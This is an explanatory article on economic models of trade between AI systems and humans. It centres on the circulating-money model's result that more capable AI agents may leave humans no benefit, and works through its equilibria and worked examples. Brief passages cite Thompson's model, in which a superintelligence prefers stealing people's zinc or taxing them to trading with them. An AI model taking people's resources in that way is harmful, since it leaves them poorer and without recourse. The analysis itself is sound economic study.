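# Can more capable AI agents leave less capable ones with no benefit? Equilibrium results and the sharing of gains from AI

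## What does it mean for a stronger agent to bring a weaker one no benefit?

The economics of advanced AI studies what happens to production, wages and ownership when AI systems can do much of the work that people now do. Much of it concerns trade. People buy what AI systems produce, the systems or the firms that run them buy labour, land and electricity, and both sides should benefit. People rarely argue for this expectation, because a supplier that offers more for the same money seems bound to help its customers, who can turn down any offer they dislike.

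*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, a March 2026 paper by Cai, Lu, Xu, Xu and Zheng, disputes this. Superintelligence here means AI whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans. The paper models an economy in which humans and AI systems pass a fixed stock of money among themselves (the "circulating-money model"). It proves that in some equilibria the more powerful AI systems contribute nothing to the less capable humans. In these equilibria, the humans do best to buy nothing from the AI systems, even though the systems are not hostile and offer buyers more per dollar than any human seller does.

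"No benefit" can mean anything from a missed opportunity to a serious loss, so how worrying it is depends on the meaning. Distinguishing these cases requires a few terms from economics.

### Agents, equilibria and gains from trade

An agent is any party that buys and sells, whether a person, an AI system or a group acting as one. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the March paper by some of the same researchers, treats a country's whole population as one agent when the subject is international trade, and all of one technology company's AI systems as another.

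An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. If everyone in a country drives on the left, for example, no single driver gains by moving to the right. An equilibrium can still be a bad arrangement, because all the agents might do better if they changed their choices together.

Yang and colleagues give an example in which two humans, H1 and H2, and one AI system share a single unit of money, and whoever holds the unit spends it. H1 gets a benefit of 100 by buying from the AI and only 5 by buying from H2. H2 gets 80 from the AI and 100 from H1. The AI gets 1,000 by doing its own work and 30 by hiring either human. In the equilibrium the paper describes, the humans buy only from each other and the AI buys only from itself.

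The AI spends on itself because 1,000 is more than 30. H1 buys from H2, although it gets only 5 from H2 and would get 100 from the AI, because a unit spent on H2 comes back. H2 spends it on H1, so H1 has it again two steps later and can buy another 5. The AI would keep spending the unit on itself, so H1 would get 100 once and nothing after that. After 21 purchases from H2, H1 has received 105, more than the 100 from the AI.

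This works only if H1 is patient. Yang and colleagues compare 5/(1 − γ²) with 100, where γ is the weight H1 gives to a benefit one step away relative to the same benefit now, and they require γ to be close to 1. Solving the inequality puts the threshold at about 0.975. To meet it, H1 must be very patient if a step is a year, but hardly patient at all if a step is a day. The example is also a little weaker than it looks, because only H1 turns down a better offer. H2 gives nothing up, since H1 was its better supplier from the start.

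Gains from trade are the total benefit the parties get from trading, compared with not trading. Suppose a farmer will sell a sack of wheat for anything above $10 and a baker will pay up to $16. If they trade, the gains are $6 whatever the price. The price only determines how they split it. At $12, the farmer's share, or surplus, is $2 and the baker's is $4.

Two more terms explain why so many economists expect gains. An agent has an absolute advantage in a good if it produces more of it from the same inputs than another agent does. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other goods to produce it than the other agent does. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) gives the example of a superintelligence that might make zinc better than people can and still do well to leave the job to them, because it could use the same computing power for interstellar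 engineering or designing nanomachines. The superintelligence then has the absolute advantage in zinc, and people have the comparative advantage. CORE Econ's *Unit 2 Technology and incentives*, a chapter of an economics textbook, uses two people who grow apples and wheat to make the general point that both can benefit even when one specialises in a good that the other could produce at lower cost.

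By this reasoning, even a machine that is better at everything can gain by buying human work, and people can gain by selling it, which makes a result of zero trade even more surprising. But people often read too much into comparative advantage. *On comparative advantage and agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the principle determines which party should do which task to maximize their total output, but not what either party earns.

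### Three ways to end up with nothing

The following example, with invented numbers, shows the different things that "no benefit" can mean. Ana grows vegetables on a rented field and clears $10 a day after paying $2 in rent. A nearby firm runs an AI system that earns $100 a day on its own. If the AI planned Ana's planting and sales and Ana did repairs at the firm's site, they would earn $130 a day together instead of $110, so the gains from trade would be $20. If they split the gains evenly, Ana would have $20 a day and the AI $110, which is roughly what people picture when they say that a better supplier helps its customers.

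The first possibility is that Ana and the AI do not trade. She still has $10, the AI still has $100, and they do not create the extra $20. The AI has made Ana neither better nor worse off.

Alternatively, they trade and the firm sets the terms. It offers Ana a cent more than she makes alone and keeps the rest, so she ends up with $10.01 and the AI with almost $120. For Ana, this is almost the same as not trading, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to help her. Trade creates a $20 surplus, and a tax, a union or a rival firm could move some of it to Ana. A better bargaining position wouldn't help her if nobody traded, because there would be no surplus to divide.

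Finally, the AI's presence could leave Ana with less than before. Suppose the firm wants land for a data centre and pays $6 a day for fields like hers. Ana's landlord now asks the same. She keeps the field, pays $4 a day more than she used to, and is left with $6 a day after rent. She is poorer because she and the AI need the same kind of land, even though it has neither traded with her nor stolen from her.

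A stronger agent that steals from a weaker one also brings it no benefit. In one model in Thompson's paper, a superintelligence wants zinc that people own, and it can trade for the zinc, steal it, or ignore the people. For people who have produced plenty of zinc, trade is best, being ignored is second, and theft is worst. The superintelligence prefers theft, then trade, then ignoring them.

In the same model, the weaker side can end up worse off even without trade or theft, because the stronger side's existence changes how the weaker side behaves. People who expect any surplus zinc to be stolen produce only enough to live on. If the superintelligence is too impatient to pay them in advance for more, it ignores them, and they stay at subsistence. It has taken nothing from them, but they have less than if they had felt safe enough to produce a surplus.

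Whether Ana benefits also depends on the baseline, and there are two natural ones. She can compare her income with what she would get today by refusing to trade, or with what she had before the AI arrived. Suppose that, with the rent at $6, the firm offers her a full-time job that leaves her with $7 a day. She takes it because she would have only $6 if she refused, but she still has $3 less than the $10 she had before the AI arrived. Someone who says that Ana benefits from AI and someone who says that AI has made her poorer are then both right, because they are using different baselines.

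The theorem of Cai and co-authors concerns the first outcome, the absence of trade. In the equilibria it describes, the humans buy only from each other or themselves, the AI systems do likewise, and no money passes between the groups. Since the groups don't trade, the AI systems can't force bad terms on the humans. They also can't bid up the humans' rent, because the model contains no land, energy or other scarce resource for the two groups to compete over. "Useless" in the title should therefore be read literally, and not as "harmful", which the theorem does not support.

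### Who is irrelevant to whom

Two claims about economic irrelevance are also easy to confuse. One is that superintelligence is economically irrelevant to humans, meaning that they gain nothing from it. The other is that humans are economically irrelevant to superintelligence, meaning that it has no use for their work. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) comes close to the second claim and rejects the first. The paper models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Restrepo defines as the know-how to do every kind of valuable work with compute, the computing capacity that AI systems run on. As compute grows without limit, AI takes over all the work that growth depends on, and the share of total income that goes to wages (the labour share) shrinks towards zero. Restrepo writes that if half of all people stopped working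 today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

Yet total wages in this economy never fall below their level before AGI. If a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced exactly as people did before, they would earn pre-AGI wages. In a competitive economy, such a move can't raise total output, so these workers must already contribute at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it. Because they are paid what they contribute, they must already earn at least pre-AGI wages as a group. Some workers may still earn less than before, even if total wages rise.

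It also depends on labour and compute being the only scarce things. Restrepo points out that the argument fails if production needs other finite resources, because the zone then has to compete for them with the AGI economy, as Ana does for the field. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and partly because wages and the returns to land, taken together, would still rise. In Ana's case, though, the returns to land go to her landlord, who gains the $4 that she loses.

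How irrelevant human work would become is open to dispute. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies jobs that people would keep for a while, such as deciding what AI agents should aim for and checking their output, since unchecked output can create liabilities. It calls people's advantage in these jobs "strictly provisional". According to *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), human specialists can remain worth hiring alongside AI that outperforms them if their wages are low enough to reflect their relative productivity and the cost of compute, but high enough to match what they could get elsewhere. Such a wage may not exist. In one of the paper's examples, the number of human specialists at a firm falls from 4.58 to zero as the AI becomes more competent, and the firm continues with AI alone.

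Conversely, people can be useful to a superintelligence and gain nothing from it, even under ordinary assumptions. When the firm kept the whole $20, Ana's work was worth $20 a day to it but left her almost no better off. Thompson describes a harsher case, in which a single superintelligence has no rivals and people cannot escape it. It values what they produce because, as in comparative advantage, its own computing power has better uses. If it is patient, it therefore taxes them, taking part of their output and leaving enough to keep them working. It never trades with them, because it gains more by taxing them. Their output matters a great deal to the superintelligence, which gives them some protection against ruin in this model, but they are not paid for it and end up worse off.

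In the equilibria of Cai and co-authors, both kinds of irrelevance hold, and one causes the other. The AI systems have no reason to buy from humans, so money that humans spent on AI would never return to them, and humans therefore don't buy from the AI. In Restrepo's economy, people keep selling their work even though the economy could manage without it. An hour of human work still saves a little compute, and the wage settles at or below the value of that compute. The circulating-money model doesn't allow this adjustment because it fixes how much benefit a dollar buys from each seller, so humans can't attract AI buyers by charging less.

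## When do two agents trade in the circulating-money model?

The circulating-money model began as an argument for buying locally. In *To AI or not to AI*, Cai, Xu and Xu (2023) argued that people have a selfish reason to buy from local producers, apart from the usual moral and environmental ones, because money spent locally is more likely to come back to the buyer. By the same reasoning, an AI service with a low price can be expensive for a community if the provider spends little of its income there.

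In a March 2026 paper, Cai and co-authors use this model to study what happens when every agent, not just one, chooses its spending this way. Two agents trade only if each gets at least twice as much per dollar from the other as from itself, and even then they may not.

### How the money moves

In every period, each agent spends all the money it holds on other agents' products or on its own (self-production). It divides its spending in fixed proportions, however rich or poor it becomes. Yang and colleagues point out that hiring counts as buying, because an employer buys labour.

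The proportions make up a table called the spending matrix, P. The entry in row i and column j is the fraction of agent j's money that goes to agent i, so each column describes one buyer and adds up to 1. If x(t) lists how much money each agent holds in period t, then

x(t+1) = P x(t)

In words, an agent's money next period is whatever all the agents, including itself, spend on it in this one.

With only two agents, A and B, the whole matrix comes down to two numbers. Let p be the share of its money that A spends on B, and q the share that B spends on A. Then

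A's money next period = (1 − p) × A's money now + q × B's money now

Suppose A and B start with $50 each, A spends 20% of its money on B, and B spends 60% of its money on A. After one period A has the $40 it spent on itself plus $30 from B, or $70. A period later it has $74, then $74.80, and its holdings approach $75. When A has $75 and B has $25, 20% of A's money and 60% of B's are both $15, so each agent pays the other what it receives and the holdings stop changing.

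In general, once the holdings have settled, p times A's share of the money equals q times B's share. Since the two shares add up to 1, A's long-run share is q/(p + q) and B's is p/(p + q). A's share shrinks as A buys more from B and grows as B buys more from A. This process is a Markov chain, and the settled shares are its stationary distribution. Markov chains normally describe probabilities, but the fractions here are parts of a budget.

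The starting amounts usually make no difference. If A had started with $1 and B with $99, A would still have ended up with $75. But if neither agent buys from the other, the formula is undefined because p + q is zero, and each agent keeps what it had. In 2023, Cai and colleagues avoided this case by assuming that money could eventually travel from any agent to any other. The 2026 paper includes no trade among the outcomes it studies, so it gives each agent half the money at the start. If each agent spends everything on the other, their holdings swap every period and each has half on average.

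### What each agent wants

An agent's payoff is its long-run money share multiplied by the average utility it gets per dollar. It therefore wants both good value for its money and money to spend, and these aims can conflict.

Cai and colleagues give an example of three agents in which the supplier offering the most utility per dollar can be the worse choice in the long run. Agent 1 gets about 1.53 units of utility per dollar from Agent 2 and 1.39 from Agent 3, so Agent 2 looks like the better supplier. But Agent 3 spends half its money on Agent 1. If Agent 2 spends very little on Agent 1, Agent 1's best strategy is to buy mostly from Agent 3, which brings it more than ten times as much long-run utility as buying from Agent 2. This is because more money returns to Agent 1 when it buys from Agent 3. Solving their matrix for the case where Agent 2 spends nothing on Agent 1 shows that Agent 1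 ends up with 25% of the money if it buys only from Agent 3, compared with less than 2% if it buys only from Agent 2.

They summarised the effect with a "real price", the price at which a single purchase would give the buyer as much utility as the extra spending adds to its long-run average. In another of their examples, Agent 2 charges 0.50 for a unit and Agent 3 charges about 1.22, but Agent 2's real price is much higher.

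The 2023 paper calculated utility per dollar by dividing the utility of a unit of product by its price, with the prices listed in a separate matrix, C. The 2026 paper drops C and starts from utility per dollar. This changes the mathematics little, because the prices in C were fixed too.

The two-agent case needs four of these numbers:

| Buyer | Utility per dollar spent on itself | Utility per dollar spent on the other agent |
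|---|---|---|
| A | a | b |
| B | d | c |

A's average utility per dollar is pb + (1 − p)a, so its payoff is

q[pb + (1 − p)a]/(p + q)

and B's payoff, by the same steps, is

p[qc + (1 − q)d]/(p + q)

Cai and colleagues suggested that self-production, in which an agent pays itself, can be read more loosely as money that goes to an outsider who spends all of it on the agent's products. If A is a town, for example, a could be what its residents get from a dollar spent with each other.

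### All or nothing

Suppose A gets 1 unit of value per dollar it spends on itself and 3 per dollar it spends on B. In the model, A's best choice depends on how much B buys from A in return, whereas an ordinary shopper would spend everything on B.

If B spends 60% of its money on A, then A's payoff is 1 if it buys nothing from B, 1.05 if it spends 20% of its money on B, and 1.125 if it spends all of it, so A should spend all its money on B. If B spends only 40% on A, A's payoffs for the same three choices are 1, 0.93 and 0.86, so A should buy nothing from B, even though B's products are still three times as good as A's own.

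A never does better with a mixture than with one of the extremes. Differentiating its payoff with respect to p gives

q[(b − a)q − a]/(p + q)²

The sign depends only on (b − a)q − a, which doesn't contain p. If this expression is positive, spending more on B always helps A, so A should spend everything on B. If it is negative, spending more on B always hurts A, so A should spend nothing on B. When b is greater than a, A switches at q = a/(b − a), where it is indifferent among all its options.

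The reason is easier to see by following a single dollar. A dollar that A spends on itself returns to A the next period, so it gives A utility a every period. A dollar that A spends on B returns only when B spends it on A. If B spends a share q of its money on A each period, the dollar stays with B for 1/q periods on average, and the round trip takes 1 + 1/q periods on average. A gets utility b once per round trip, so buying from B is worthwhile only if b is at least a(1 + 1/q), the same condition as before.

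| Share of B's money spent on A | How many times better than A's own products B's must be |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 11 |

The top row shows the doubling condition. Even if B spends all its money on A's products, A has money to spend only every other period, so B's products must be at least twice as good as A's own to make up for the periods when it has none. This holds for an agent that cares only about its long-run average, but an impatient agent would accept less than double.

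### The equilibria

In six propositions, the 2026 paper works out which combinations of p and q are equilibria.

No trade is always an equilibrium (Proposition 1). If B buys nothing from A, any dollar that A spends on B never comes back, so A's long-run money share falls to zero and its payoff falls with it. A does better to keep its half of the money and spend it on itself, which gives it a payoff of a/2. The same is true of B if A buys nothing. This holds even if each agent finds the other's products a thousand times as useful as its own.

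Full trade, in which both agents spend everything on each other, is an equilibrium when both agents' doubling conditions hold, meaning b is at least 2a and c is at least 2d (Proposition 5).

When b is greater than 2a and c is greater than 2d, there is also an equilibrium with partial trade (Proposition 2). A spends the share p = d/(c − d) on B, and B spends the share q = a/(b − a) on A. A's share depends on B's numbers because it must leave B indifferent, and B's share depends on A's numbers for the same reason.

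In the partial-trade equilibrium, A is indifferent to how much it spends on B, so its payoff is a, the same as if it spent nothing on B and ended up with all the money. This payoff doesn't depend on b, the quality of B's products. If b rises from 3 to 10 while a stays at 1, the share that B spends on A falls from 1/2 to 1/9 and A's payoff is still 1. B can therefore improve its products a great deal without A gaining anything, even though the two trade. The equilibrium is fragile, because A would want to spend everything on B if B spent slightly more than this share on A, and would want to stop buying if B spent slightly less.

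Propositions 3 and 4 cover the boundary cases, where one agent's utility exactly doubles. If b = 2a and B spends everything on A, then A gets utility a whatever share p it spends, so it can choose any p. B is willing to keep spending everything as long as p is at least d/(c − d). With a = d = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, p can be anything from 1/2 to 1. If c = 2d instead, the roles are reversed.

| Equilibrium | Spending shares | Condition | A's payoff |
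|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | p = 0, q = 0 | None | a/2 |
| Partial trade | p = d/(c − d), q = a/(b − a) | b > 2a and c > 2d | a |
| Full trade | p = 1, q = 1 | b ≥ 2a and c ≥ 2d | b/2 |
| B spends everything, A may split | q = 1, p from d/(c − d) to 1 | b = 2a and c ≥ 2d | a |
| A spends everything, B may split | p = 1, q from a/(b − a) to 1 | c = 2d and b ≥ 2a | qb/(1 + q) |

By Proposition 6, if either agent gets less than twice as much from the other as from itself, the only equilibrium is no trade. Suppose A gets a hundred times as much from B as from itself, but B gets only 1.9 times as much from A. A would be willing to trade, but B would rather accept A's money and spend it on itself. A would then run out of money, so A doesn't buy either.

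The proof of Proposition 6 has a small gap. To rule out one-sided buying, it relies on the claim that an agent losing all its money could do better by keeping it. That is true only if the agent benefits from its own products, but the stated assumptions allow a or d to be zero. If d is zero and A buys nothing, B's long-run payoff is zero whether or not it buys from A, so B can spend all its money on A's products in equilibrium. The proposition holds if a and d are both positive.

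The paper also contains some misprints, so the table above follows the payoff formulas. Proposition 4 requires a = 2b instead of b = 2a, which a later remark in the paper gives correctly. The paper's summary of the equilibria has b ≤ a(1 + q)/q instead of b ≥ a(1 + q)/q, and its prose swaps b and c. These misprints don't affect the doubling condition.

### A prisoner's dilemma below double, a stag hunt above

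The doubling condition determines when the two agents can trade in equilibrium, but not whether trading would make them better off. The comparison below, which goes beyond the paper's own proofs, helps answer that. Each agent's best choice is almost always all or nothing, so four cases cover most of the game. The last two columns use a = 1, with b = 1.5 and then b = 3.

| A spends on B | B spends on A | A's money share | A's payoff | If b = 1.5 | If b = 3 |
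|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | 1 | a | 1 | 1 |
| Everything | Everything | 1/2 | b/2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 1/2 | a/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a = d = 1 and b = c = 1.5, each agent gets 50% more value from the other's products than from its own. Each would get 0.75 if both bought and 0.5 if neither did. But if B buys, A can get 1 by refusing to buy. If B doesn't buy, A gets 0.5 by refusing and nothing by buying. A does better to refuse in both cases, and so does B, so neither buys and each gets 0.5.

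This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties whose individual interests lead them to an outcome that is worse for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives the usual names for the payoffs. Each player gets the "reward" if both cooperate and the "punishment" if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the "temptation" and the cooperator gets the "sucker" payoff. In this model, the temptation is a, the reward is b/2, the punishment is a/2 and the sucker payoff is zero. Whenever b is between a and 2a, these payoffs rank from highest to lowest in that order, as a prisoner's dilemma requires.

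In that range, the absence of trade is a loss. The agents have something useful to offer each other, but they refuse to trade because each would rather collect the other's money than pass it on. If b is below a, however, A does better with no trade than with full trade.

When b = c = 3 and B buys, A gets 1.5 by buying too and only 1 by refusing, so A no longer has a reason to refuse. Full trade gives each agent 1.5, partial trade (where each spends half its money on the other) gives each 1, and no trade gives each 0.5. All three are equilibria, but both agents prefer full trade.

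Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Neither hunter wants to cheat, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the other will do. In the model, an agent that spends everything on a partner who doesn't buy anything in return loses all its money, so even a little doubt can matter.

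How much doubt matters depends on b. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to spend everything on A or nothing. A expects b/4 if it buys from B and 3a/4 if it refuses, so it will buy only if b is at least 3a. If b is between 2a and 3a, the two agents could trade in equilibrium, but with even odds neither would buy from the other.

In a stag hunt, the agents will trade if each is confident that the other will buy, and a public announcement by each might be enough to give them that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, announcements don't help, because each agent would still prefer not to buy, whether or not it believed the other. They would trade only if something bound them to buy or changed their payoffs.

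Repetition can support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is cheated in one round can refuse to cooperate in the next. Agents in the circulating-money model can't retaliate this way, because their spending shares are fixed from the start.

But reacting wouldn't help them. Suppose A and B spend a dollar on each other every period, and each stops for good if the other ever fails to pay. By trading, A gets b from its dollar instead of a, a gain of b − a each period. If A once keeps its dollar while B still pays, it loses that gain from then on, but it has an extra dollar to spend on itself in every later period, worth a each time. B can stop buying but can't get the dollar back, so this benefit is permanent, whereas cheating in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma brings a benefit for only one round. A therefore does better by cheating unless b − a is at least a, which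 is the doubling condition again.

Whether the game counts as a prisoner's dilemma also depends on how much money each agent starts with. If each starts with half and b = 1.5a, both prefer full trade to no trade. But if A starts with 90% of the money, it gets 0.9a without trade and only 0.75a with full trade, which would leave it with half the money. A would then lose from full trade, while B would gain. The doubling condition doesn't change, because it compares buying with refusing when the other agent is willing to buy, and the starting amounts don't matter in that case.

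The condition is harder to meet when an agent is more capable, because a is what A gets from itself. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an AI system gets 1,000 from its own work and 30 from hiring a human. In a two-agent version of this model, the human would have to offer it at least 2,000 per dollar before it would trade, however much the human gets from the AI system. The only equilibrium would therefore be no trade. The same one-sided lack of interest in trading explains the paper's results for three or more agents.

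## When do stronger agents contribute nothing to weaker ones?

In a two-agent economy, a human has nobody else to buy from if the AI system won't trade, but in a larger economy humans can also trade with each other. Cai and co-authors prove six theorems about economies of three or more agents. The title of their March 2026 paper is based on Theorem 6, which concerns two "more powerful" AI agents and two "less capable" humans. If every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI system than from either human, no money passes between the two groups in equilibrium.

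The proof shows separately that each group refuses to buy from the other. Both steps depend on how long money takes to return to the agent that spent it.

### How long a dollar takes to come back

An agent's long-run share of the money is 1 divided by the average number of periods a dollar takes to come back after the agent spends it. If dollars take four periods on average to return, the agent holds a quarter of all the money. This follows from a standard result about Markov chains in the textbook chapter *Introduction to Finite Markov Chains*.

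The earlier example, in which A ended up with $75 of the $100, shows how this works. A spent 80% of its money on itself, and that money came back after one period. The 20% it spent on B took an average of 2⅔ periods to come back. The average over all of A's spending is 4/3 periods, so A's share of the money is 1 divided by 4/3, or 75%.

A rule for choosing a supplier follows, although Cai and co-authors don't state it. The best seller is the one with the highest utility per dollar divided by the average number of periods the dollar takes to return. Splitting the money among several sellers never does better. A dollar spent on another agent always takes at least two periods to return, so the doubling condition holds for any number of agents.

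Two more results from the same chapter cover economies in which money can't get from every agent to every other. If even a little of an agent's money can reach a group that never sends it back, the agent's long-run share is zero. And if several groups each keep their money to themselves, how much each group ends up with depends on how much it started with.

### Why neither group buys from the other

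The core of the argument is Theorem 2, which covers an economy of three agents. If Agent 1 gets more per dollar from itself than from Agent 2 or Agent 3, there is an equilibrium in which Agent 1 buys only from itself, and Agents 2 and 3 trade with each other as they would in a two-agent economy. Yang and colleagues' example of two humans and one AI system fits this theorem.

The condition in Theorem 2 concerns only what Agent 1 gets, not what it offers others. A hermit meets this condition if he grows better food for himself than anyone would sell him, even if nobody wants his food. So self-sufficiency is enough to keep Agent 1 out of trade, whether or not it is powerful.

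Theorem 6 applies the same reasoning to two groups. An AI system that spends money on a human would get more utility per dollar by spending it on itself, because every buyer gets more from an AI seller than from a human one. The money would also come back sooner, so the AI system's long-run share would rise. Its payoff is its utility per dollar times its long-run share, so an AI system that buys from a human can always do better by buying from itself instead, whatever the humans do.

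The humans refuse to buy from the AI systems because the AI systems never buy from them. A dollar that a human spends on an AI system can circulate among the AI systems but can't return to humans, so a human who spends even 1% of their money this way has a long-run share of zero and a payoff of zero. They would get more by keeping their money and buying their own products.

The proof has a gap like the one in Proposition 6, because the paper allows an agent to get no value from its own products. Suppose this is true of both humans, and both spend all their money on an AI system. Neither can gain by changing its spending alone. A human who keeps its money has nothing useful to buy with it, and if it buys from the other human, the other human spends that money on the AI system one period later. This is an equilibrium in which humans buy from AI, contrary to the theorem, and end up with no money.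 The second half of Theorem 2, which rules out purchases from Agent 1, has the same problem. Assuming that each human gets some value from its own products closes the gap.

### An economy of two AI systems and two people

The following example, with invented numbers, meets the conditions of Theorem 6. Alpha and Beta are AI systems, Carl and Dina are people, and each starts with $25.

| Buyer | From itself | From the other member of its group | From either member of the other group |
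|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha or Beta | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Carl or Dina | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Each AI system gets more than twice as much from the other AI system as from itself, and each person gets more than twice as much from the other person. In one equilibrium, Alpha and Beta therefore spend everything on each other, as do Carl and Dina. Alpha and Beta get 250 each per period, and Carl and Dina get 75 each. If the AI systems disappeared along with their $50, Carl and Dina would still get 75 each, so the AI systems contribute nothing to them.

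Alpha gets 10 from Beta every two periods, or 5 per period. Buying from Carl would get it 3, and the money would take at least two periods to return, so Alpha would get at most 1.5 per period. To win Alpha's business, Carl would have to offer at least 10 per dollar, even if he immediately spent all his earnings on Alpha. This is more than twice what Alpha gets from itself, because Carl is also competing with Beta.

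Now suppose Carl spends 10% of his money on Alpha and the other 90% on Dina. In the first period he gets 92.5 instead of 75. But from the fifth period on he gets less than 75 because he has less money to spend, and after 11 periods his total is lower than if he had bought only from Dina.

Carl and Dina's combined money falls by 10% every two periods. It drops from $50 to about $25 in about 13 periods, and to about 26 cents after 100. Dina starts losing money in the second period, although she has bought nothing from the AI system, Alpha. If Carl keeps buying from Alpha, her best response is to stop buying from him and keep whatever he pays her, so his purchases can also end the trade between the two people.

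The better Alpha is compared with Dina, the more patient Carl must be to avoid this. Suppose a dollar spent on Alpha gives him a benefit of 10 once, while a dollar spent on Dina gives him 3 every second period. Before discounting, four purchases from Dina are worth more than one from Alpha. Under Yang and colleagues' form of discounting, he prefers Dina if he gives a benefit one period away at least 84% of the weight of a benefit now. In their example, the threshold was about 97.5%.

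The two groups don't trade with each other, but both would gain if they did. Suppose Carl and Dina each spent 25% of their money on the AI systems, Alpha and Beta each spent one-sixth of theirs on the people, and everyone spent the rest within their own group. The people's combined money would settle at $40 and the AI systems' at $60, with $10 passing each way in every period. The AI systems would get a total of 530 instead of 500, and the people 190 instead of 150.

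Everyone would be better off under this arrangement, but it is not an equilibrium. The AI systems would gain by accepting the people's $10 and sending nothing back, and the people would then have to stop buying. As in the prisoner's dilemma between two agents, a promise wouldn't solve the problem unless something bound the AI systems to keep it.

### Some equilibria or all of them?

The more powerful agents contribute nothing in "some equilibria" according to the paper's abstract, and in "any" equilibrium according to its introduction. The two claims hold under different conditions.

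The existence of some equilibrium in which stronger agents contribute nothing to weaker ones requires almost no conditions. Theorem 1 extends the two-agent result to three or more agents, showing that there is always an equilibrium in which each agent buys only from itself. But each agent refuses to buy from the others only because they do the same, so the agents may be able to leave this equilibrium by changing their spending together, as in the stag hunt.

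The result holds in any equilibrium only under the full conditions of Theorem 6. The AI systems then refuse to buy from humans whatever the humans do, so there is no equilibrium in which they buy from humans. The example with Carl and Dina has nine equilibria, because each pair can trade fully, partly or not at all. Regardless of what the AI systems do, the two people get 75, 50 or 25 each, depending on how they trade with each other.

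Theorem 6 applies even if the AI systems are only 1% better than the humans, as long as they are better for every buyer. Those buyers include the AI systems themselves, so each must get more from its own products than from anything a human sells. A brilliant surgeon would not meet this condition if she got more from an average dentist than from treating her own teeth.

The proof doesn't use the other half of the assumption, that humans get more from AI systems than from each other. That half makes the result surprising, but humans would refuse to buy from AI systems anyway, because the money wouldn't come back to them. The first half, that an AI system gets more from itself than from humans, is stronger than it needs to be. Money spent on a human takes at least two periods to return, so an AI system refuses to buy from humans whenever they offer it less than twice what it gets from itself.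 For example, it would buy nothing from humans who offered it 1.9 times as much.

With even one exception, the no-trade result may hold in only some equilibria rather than all of them. Suppose Carl has a skill worth 25 per dollar to Alpha, while all the other numbers stay the same. The original equilibrium, with no trade between the groups, still exists. But there is now another, in which Alpha and Carl spend everything on each other while Beta and Dina each buy only from themselves.

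| | No trade between the groups | Alpha trades with Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 250 | 625 |
| Beta | 250 | 100 |
| Carl | 75 | 250 |
| Dina | 75 | 25 |

Carl now benefits from Alpha, getting more than three times as much as before. Dina gets a third of what she did, because Carl was her only worthwhile trading partner and now spends his money elsewhere. Beta loses Alpha as a trading partner in the same way. Carl and Dina's combined total rises from 150 to 275, so humans gain if they are counted as a group, even though Dina is worse off.

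### How greater ability can end trade

So far, we have assumed that the AI systems' abilities are fixed. If an agent that already trades becomes more capable, trade can stop, and both sides can lose.

In the two-agent model, suppose A and B each get 1 per dollar from themselves and 3 from each other. Full trade is an equilibrium and gives each a payoff of 1.5 when the total stock of money is one unit. Now suppose A improves, so that it gets 2 per dollar from itself and B gets 100 per dollar from A. A still gets only 3 per dollar from B, which is less than twice the 2 it gets from itself, so the only equilibrium is no trade. B's payoff falls to 0.5 and A's falls to 1.

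| What A improves | A's utility per dollar from itself | B's utility per dollar from A | Is full trade an equilibrium? | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3 | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Only what it sells to B | 1 | 100 | Yes | 1.5 | 50 |
| Only what it makes for itself | 2 | 3 | No | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 100 | No | 1 | 0.5 |

The payoffs in the table assume full trade wherever trade is possible. B gains a great deal when A gets better only at what it sells. But if A also gets better at meeting its own needs, B no longer buys A's products, so it gains nothing from their improvement.

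A is also worse off than it was under full trade unless it can get at least 3 per dollar from itself by working alone. Between 1.5 and 3, A would be better off without its new ability, but it can't credibly promise not to use it. These losses depend on whether the two agents were trading before. If they weren't, neither loses, because A's payoff rises from 0.5 to 1 and B's stays at 0.5.

Ordinary trade theory has a similar result. Samuelson's *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004) describes a world of two countries and two goods, in which everyone spends half their income on each good. The United States has 100 workers, who can each make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2. China has 1,000 workers, who can each make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2.

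By Samuelson's measure, real income per head without trade is 0.5 in the United States and 0.05 in China. With free trade, the United States makes only good 1 and China makes only good 2, and both incomes double. Samuelson then considered two ways China might improve.

If Chinese workers become four times as productive in good 2, which China already exports, American income per head doubles again, to 2.0, because imports become cheaper. If they instead become 16 times as productive in good 1, which China used to import, each country gives up 4 units of good 1 to make a unit of good 2. Neither then has a comparative advantage, so trade stops. American income per head falls from 1.0 to 0.5, while China's rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

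In both models, then, a partner's progress helps when it improves what the partner sells, and can hurt when it improves what the partner used to buy. The weaker or less fortunate side falls back to, but not below, what it would have had without trade. However, Samuelson's China gains from the improvement that ends trade, while A can lose from its own, because the improvement may be too small to make up for the lost trade.

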